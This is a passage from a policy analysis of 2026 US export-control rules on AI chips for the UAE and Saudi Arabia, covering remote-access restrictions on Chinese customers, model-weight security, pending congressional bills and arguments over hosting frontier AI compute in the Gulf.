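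They were largely right at the time. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud is not an export, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company still needed a license to receive the chips, even at a site outside China, but it could often rent the use of chips that someone else owned. License conditions were an important way to prevent such rentals, and the July rule dropped the license requirement for the UAE's biggest buyers.

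The requirement for approval of "all end users" would seem to answer this charge if it covered remote customers, but they may not count as end users if renting out a chip isn't an export. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), by lawyers at Skadden, advises companies to check every end user against the list. BIS probably didn't intend the requirement to cover every cloud customer, because a commercial cloud could hardly function if all its customers had to be on such a short list.

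Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, argues in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that the rule is narrower than press reports suggested, because BIS must approve recipients by name and the underlying controls remain. That is true for the UAE as a whole but less reassuring about AI chips, since the approved recipients already include G42 and the American companies that will operate Stargate UAE.

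Companies on the approved list are still subject to part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts particular uses and users. BIS put its November 2026 rule on remote access in that part, so the rule applies to G42 and the American companies in the UAE as well as to HUMAIN.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license before sending chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers data centers that take on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to keep serving them.

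The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. By Nvidia's published specifications, that is roughly 750 H100s, the company's main AI chip before Blackwell, or a few hundred Blackwells. A few hundred chips is around 1% of the 35,000 approved for G42 in 2025, so the rule should cover any Chinese customer large enough to train a frontier model in the Gulf.

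The rule still has gaps. BIS will consider license applications case by case, so it could approve some Chinese customers. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Operators must check who owns their customers, but shell companies can defeat such checks, as Patel and colleagues note in discussing Huawei's past chip purchases.

The rule also affects the Gulf's business plans. Marks thought Chinese companies were the most natural customers for spare Saudi capacity, since American AI companies had already arranged most of their training compute through 2027. HUMAIN now has to fill its data centers mostly with other customers, or persuade the US government to license the Chinese ones.

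### Who protects model weights?

The July criticism about model weights has held up better. Just Security's contributors warned that weights might become harder to protect in the Gulf because Washington would have less visibility and legal authority there. The November rule limits who can rent the chips but does little to stop someone from stealing a model that runs on them. It also formally removed the diffusion rule's export category for model weights, which BIS had never enforced.

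The July rule contains no security standard for data centers on the approved list. The conditions on the November 2025 licenses presumably still apply to chips that G42 bought under them, but not to chips it buys without a license. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, has called some of the commentary inaccurate and argues that the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He could be right if closer cooperation leads to better safeguards, but the rule doesn't require them.

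In practice, protection will depend heavily on the companies. Patel and colleagues describe four layers:

- Cyber defenses keep intruders out of the network and customers separate from one another.
- Hardware controls keep the weights in protected storage and limit how fast data can leave.
- Physical security includes cameras and unannounced inspections.
- Staff screening reduces the risk that an insider will help a thief.

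American operators can handle much of the first two themselves, and they have strong reasons to, since their models cost billions of dollars to develop. They have less control over the last two in a country where a local company builds the site and the state controls who enters. A company that doubts those protections can run a weaker model in the Gulf instead of its best one, but that would undercut the promise to give the UAE the most advanced AI.

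### What Congress may change

BIS wrote the July rule without a public comment period, and a later administration could reverse it in the same way. Congress may also tighten the terms. Supporters of tougher controls want to add three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. It would affect the Gulf only indirectly, unless Congress widened the list of countries.
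- The Chip Security Act would affect the Gulf directly. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of detecting illegal diversion for advanced chips exported to any foreign country. That would apparently include license-free shipments to G42.
- The MATCH Act is another export-control measure aimed at China.

The Chip Security Act could prove weak. The department could choose from several methods, including periodic audits and software that checks a chip's location. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits work only if they are random or at very short notice, and that the deadlines are too long. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point about audits is hard to dispute.

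Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three bills for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add them to the defense package. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text, so the provisions could still change. Even if the Chip Security Act passes this month, the Commerce Department could take until December 2027 to require the new checks, eight months after G42's current approval expires.

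## Does hosting AI in the Gulf serve US interests or spread control of advanced AI?

Analysts disagree about how much American AI to put in the Gulf and what the United States should ask for in return, but few want to keep it out altogether.

There are also fewer critics than the number of critical publications suggests. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy made an early case against unlimited chip sales in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), and a year later they co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on where to build data centers. Two people who worked on the Carnegie paper also co-wrote the Just Security article on the July 2026 UAE rule, so agreement among these three sources is not independent confirmation.

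### Does hosting shut China out?

The Trump administration wants other countries to build their AI on American technology. BIS (2026) describes the United States as committed to "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. Mohammed Soliman makes the fullest case for applying this policy to the Gulf in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. He argues that hosting AI there keeps the region "anchored to the American technology stack", meaning American chips, cloud services and models. He also thinks the terms could become a template that leads countries in East Africa and South Asia to choose American suppliers over Chinese ones.

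Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in May 2025 that Beijing couldn't make a comparable offer because China couldn't produce enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, let alone export them at scale. That still seems to be true. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that China made 1 to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and expects the figure to be 1 to 2% in 2026.

So Washington didn't need to hurry to keep Chinese chips out of the Gulf. Soliman's argument is stronger as a prediction. If China can export good chips in five years, Gulf companies' software, staff and contracts will already depend on Nvidia.

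American chips also don't displace the Chinese technology that the Gulf already uses. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centers and networks there, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, written after the May 2025 agreements, gives two government examples: Abu Dhabi's TAMM public services platform ran on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei was helping build a big data platform in Riyadh. Gulf companies can also keep using open Chinese models.

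Gulf investors also hedge in other directions. MGX is backing a data center project near Paris worth more than $30 billion, with the French AI company Mistral as its main tenant, and Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing company. Just Security's contributors see these deals as a way to keep options outside both the American and Chinese ecosystems. The deals are weak evidence of disloyalty to Washington, though, because France is a US ally and a large French data center would most likely use American chips too.

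The UAE has moved closer to the United States in other ways. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the UAE, along with Israel and Qatar, was deepening its AI cooperation with Washington. Hosting probably strengthens that relationship, but it doesn't exclude China from the parts of the Gulf's AI industry that don't depend on American chips.

### Does the United States need the Gulf's power and money?

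Supporters also argue that the United States is running out of places to put data centers. CSIS notes that data centers used 4.4% of the country's power in 2023, a share that forecasters expect to triple by 2028. It concludes that grid and permitting limits are making the Gulf "increasingly indispensable". Soliman argues that the United States has to add capacity abroad to stay ahead of China, because more compute produces more capable AI.

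Whether data centers in the Gulf add to the world's computing capacity depends on whether chips or power is scarcer. If chips are scarcer, a data center in Abu Dhabi mostly moves computing from one country to another. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy raised this objection in 2025, when every major AI company was trying to buy as many chips as it could. If power is scarcer, Gulf data centers add capacity by running chips that would otherwise sit idle. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that power is a bigger problem for his company than chips, which supports Soliman's argument.

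The obvious alternative is to build more data centers in the United States. Anthropic argued for this in July 2025. Two months earlier, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had called worries about US electricity supply overblown, since much of the problem was regulation that officials could change. By June 2026 they had moved partway toward supporting building abroad, and they wrote in a Carnegie Endowment paper that the United States cannot build the AI future alone.

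The paper proposes a loose coalition of democracies, with the Gulf in a smaller role. Canada would supply hydroelectric power, Australia would supply solar power, and northern Europe would provide renewable energy and cool sites. Members would speed up approval of one another's investments, agree on common rules for testing AI models and get easier access to American chips. They could also replace much of the Gulf investment, since Norway's sovereign wealth fund alone is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

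Speed is a problem for this plan because Germany and South Korea take more than three years to bring a large site online. But Finland and Canada rank just behind the United States in the paper's financial model, and an 18-month delay caused by war would put the UAE behind all three. So a few well-chosen allies could compete with the Gulf, even if the whole coalition could not.

American voters have made it harder to build data centers at home. In AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), Jesse Marks cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. In another survey, local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire, citing CNBC, counted 41 such measures in 10 states.

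These votes fall well short of a national ban. Developers can still move to counties and states with less opposition, though each lost site delays them. The results weaken Anthropic's case and strengthen the case for building some capacity abroad. They give less support for choosing the Gulf over allied democracies, although voters in those democracies could also turn against data centers.

The Trump administration has also sent mixed signals about building abroad. In November 2026 Trump threatened to tax companies that do so. *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (MEED, 2026) reports that the threat adds risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that the uncertainty could give Gulf technology companies an edge. Both could be right, because a tax that kept American operators away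 would leave the Gulf with less compute but more control over it, as G42 and HUMAIN would have more of the market.

### Would hosting give autocracies leverage?

The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that governments gain power over AI by hosting it. They can tax and inspect data centers, require foreign companies to work with local partners, and demand a say in which safety tests a model must pass and how people may use it. The paper compares large hosts to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. A government hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could hurt other countries if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline.

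A host's leverage grows as tenants become more dependent on it. The main concern in Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) is that a host could threaten disruption in a diplomatic dispute because relocation would be expensive. The United States might also take on new commitments to defend the sites, just as it has an interest in defending Taiwan's chip factories. Google's charitable arm helped fund the Brookings project, and Google is one of the companies that can now ship chips to the UAE without a license.

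The Gulf's share of world compute is still small. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the most advanced AI computing and China 14%, which leaves around 11% for everyone else, including Europe and the Gulf. A single OpenAI site in Texas was running about 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips by December 2025, more than the 70,000 that Washington had just authorized for G42 and HUMAIN combined.

The Gulf's share could grow a lot by 2030, when the research group Epoch AI expects AI data centers to draw more than 100 GW worldwide. Stargate UAE and HUMAIN's 2030 target would together account for 4 GW, or up to 4% of that total. Completing the whole Abu Dhabi campus would raise the share to about 8%. If all these plans succeed, the Gulf would reach the single-digit share described in the Carnegie paper.

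Comparing computing power to oil overstates the Gulf's leverage. Oil left in the ground can be sold later, while idle chips lose value every month. A government that shut down American compute would also lose rent, replacement chips and model updates. The Carnegie paper acknowledges that hosts don't automatically control the models on their territory. The threat of a shutdown is more serious over a few weeks than over several years. AI companies can't stockpile computing power as countries stockpile oil, so a sudden shutdown during a crisis could do real damage before the host suffered most of its own losses.

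Repression is a separate concern. Tobias Feakin warns in *Silicon Sandstorms*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, that the chips could speed up surveillance, military AI and influence operations, and that Washington attached few conditions. The Carnegie paper raises the deeper concern that AI could make autocrats less reliant on skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and on large security services, which cost money.

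Limiting the size of American data centers would do little to stop a host government from using AI to surveil its citizens. A surveillance system needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model does, and a government can run it on open Chinese models. Who gets the chips and what they may do with them matter more. An OpenAI cluster serving foreign customers adds little to the host government's power over its citizens, but chips that go directly to the state could add much more. The July 2026 rule lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, receive chips without a license.

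The safety argument also depends on who runs the project. The Carnegie paper uses the Chernobyl disaster to show how officials in closed political systems hide bad news, and raises the concern that autocracies would handle dangerous AI the same way. That is a good reason to worry about a frontier model that G42 or HUMAIN trains itself. It applies less to an American company that rents space in Abu Dhabi and makes its own safety decisions, unless the host government can stop the company from reporting an accident.

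### What did the US get for the July 2026 rule?

Just Security's contributors think Washington gave up a valuable asset for very little. Beyond the reported promise of American ownership for G42, they saw no sign that the UAE had made new security commitments or concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

The contributors also raise the Trump family's financial ties to Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42. According to the article, he bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Donald Trump and Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The purchase came before the US approved chips for G42 in November 2025. The contributors say only that these ties "may also have helped" the UAE get the July rule.

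The Commerce Department gave other reasons, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and the UAE's "key role" in the US and Israeli campaign that began in February. It also described the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, with more than $1 trillion of direct investment in the United States. That investment figure seems to reflect the UAE's 2025 pledge to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years, rather than money already spent.

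These reasons explain why Washington wanted to reward the UAE, but most concern things the UAE had already done, so they don't address the complaint that the US asked for too little in future commitments. Some evidence suggests the US bargained harder before the rule. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the November 2025 chips only after pressing the UAE to make the investments it had promised.

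The timing of the cryptocurrency purchase doesn't show that it influenced either decision. The war and the investment pledges could explain both, and the approvals for HUMAIN came at the same time as those for G42. The conflict of interest still makes it harder for outsiders to trust that officials decided on security grounds alone. It could also make the policy less likely to last. Just Security's contributors expected more scrutiny if control of Congress changed, as it will in January 2027.

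### Hosting with conditions

A third position, between open access and refusal, is to allow hosting on terms that Washington can enforce. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set out a strict version in 2025. Under their proposal, American companies could build some data centers with local partners but would keep their largest and most sophisticated operations elsewhere. Emirati companies could buy only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. Both Gulf states would pass their own export control laws, and US officials would have enough access to check how the chips were used.

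Lawfare concentrates on money and influence. It proposes three main exchanges:

- Gulf states would limit their investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. Aramco's venture capital arm joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI company Zhipu in 2024. G42 gave up its Chinese holdings, but they moved to another fund that Sheikh Tahnoun controls.
- Gulf governments would replace Chinese cloud services with American ones in the most sensitive areas.
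- Gulf funds would match American investment in the region with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States. They would also help pay for American cloud services in poorer countries, as G42 and Microsoft planned to do in Kenya.

Other proposals are broader. In 2025 CNAS, a Washington security think tank, proposed continuing the partnerships with safeguards that stop either country from overtaking the US lead in compute. That condition is easy to meet, since the Gulf's plans, even if fully built, would give the region less than a tenth of the world's compute. Soliman wants the government to publish its security requirements so that companies know what they must build. Brookings suggests deciding what to host in the Gulf by type of work. It helps to be near users when answering their questions, but training can happen almost anywhere, so there is less reason to train the most valuable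 models in a risky place.

The proposals are compatible, and the United States has already adopted part of the package. But the two countries now face very different terms.

| Condition | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips for local companies | None in the July 2026 rule | Set by individual licenses |
| Security standards for data centers | None in the July 2026 rule | Unpublished license conditions |
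| Limits on large Chinese cloud customers | November 2026 rule | November 2026 rule |
| Less investment in Chinese AI | No visible concession by July 2026 | Washington could ask for it in return for licenses |

Washington has therefore given up much of its bargaining power over the UAE. Its best remaining chance to bargain is probably April 2027, when G42's temporary approval expires. BIS could attach security and investment terms to an extension, though the July rule doesn't require it to.

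Verification will be difficult in both countries. Elizabeth Dent, in The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026), argues that diplomatic assurances from G42 can't settle the questions about its past links to China. She wants independent checks on the company's ownership, operations and partners. Such checks matter because G42 could truthfully say that it had sold its Chinese holdings, even though the same man kept control of them.

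### Which arguments apply to which country?

The concern about China is somewhat stronger for Saudi Arabia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested in 2025 that the kingdom might be a less reliable partner than the UAE. China is Saudi Arabia's largest trading partner and the biggest buyer of its oil, and the kingdom works closely with Russia to keep oil prices high. Dent adds that Saudi Arabia wants control over every layer of its AI industry while continuing to work with American and Chinese companies. But China is also the UAE's largest non-oil trading partner, and the Chinese and Emirati air forces have trained together in Xinjiang. The UAE has done more than Saudi Arabia to separate its main AI company from Chinese suppliers, but it hasn't loosened its wider relationship with China very much.

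The arguments about leverage and weak terms apply mainly to the UAE, which has the larger planned campus, the most American operators and the fewest conditions. The conflict-of-interest allegations also center on Abu Dhabi. For now, Saudi Arabia matters more as a test of what the US has learned from the UAE. Just Security's contributors doubt that the US can keep favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel. If Saudi Arabia gets the same rule as the UAE, the US will lose its easiest way to impose conditions there too.

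American AI companies' need for Gulf money also mostly concerns the UAE, whose fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The amounts are small compared with the roughly $670 billion that the biggest US technology companies plan to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Even the whole OpenAI financing round of up to $30 billion that Gulf funds were reportedly discussing would be less than 5% of that. But younger AI companies have depended on outside investors, unlike Google and Microsoft, which can pay for data centers from their own profits.

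A minority shareholder can't order OpenAI to build in Abu Dhabi, but a company hoping to raise more money there may avoid criticizing the policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called fears about the Gulf deals "naive", according to RUSI. He may believe that for good reasons, but he isn't a neutral judge, because his company is due to operate Stargate UAE and has taken Emirati money. Anthropic's position is more awkward, because it argued for building in the United States and later accepted money from the Emirati fund MGX as well.

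Saudi money is scarcer but comes with more explicit terms for US companies. HUMAIN's venture fund, for example, demands computing or jobs in the kingdom in return for its investment.
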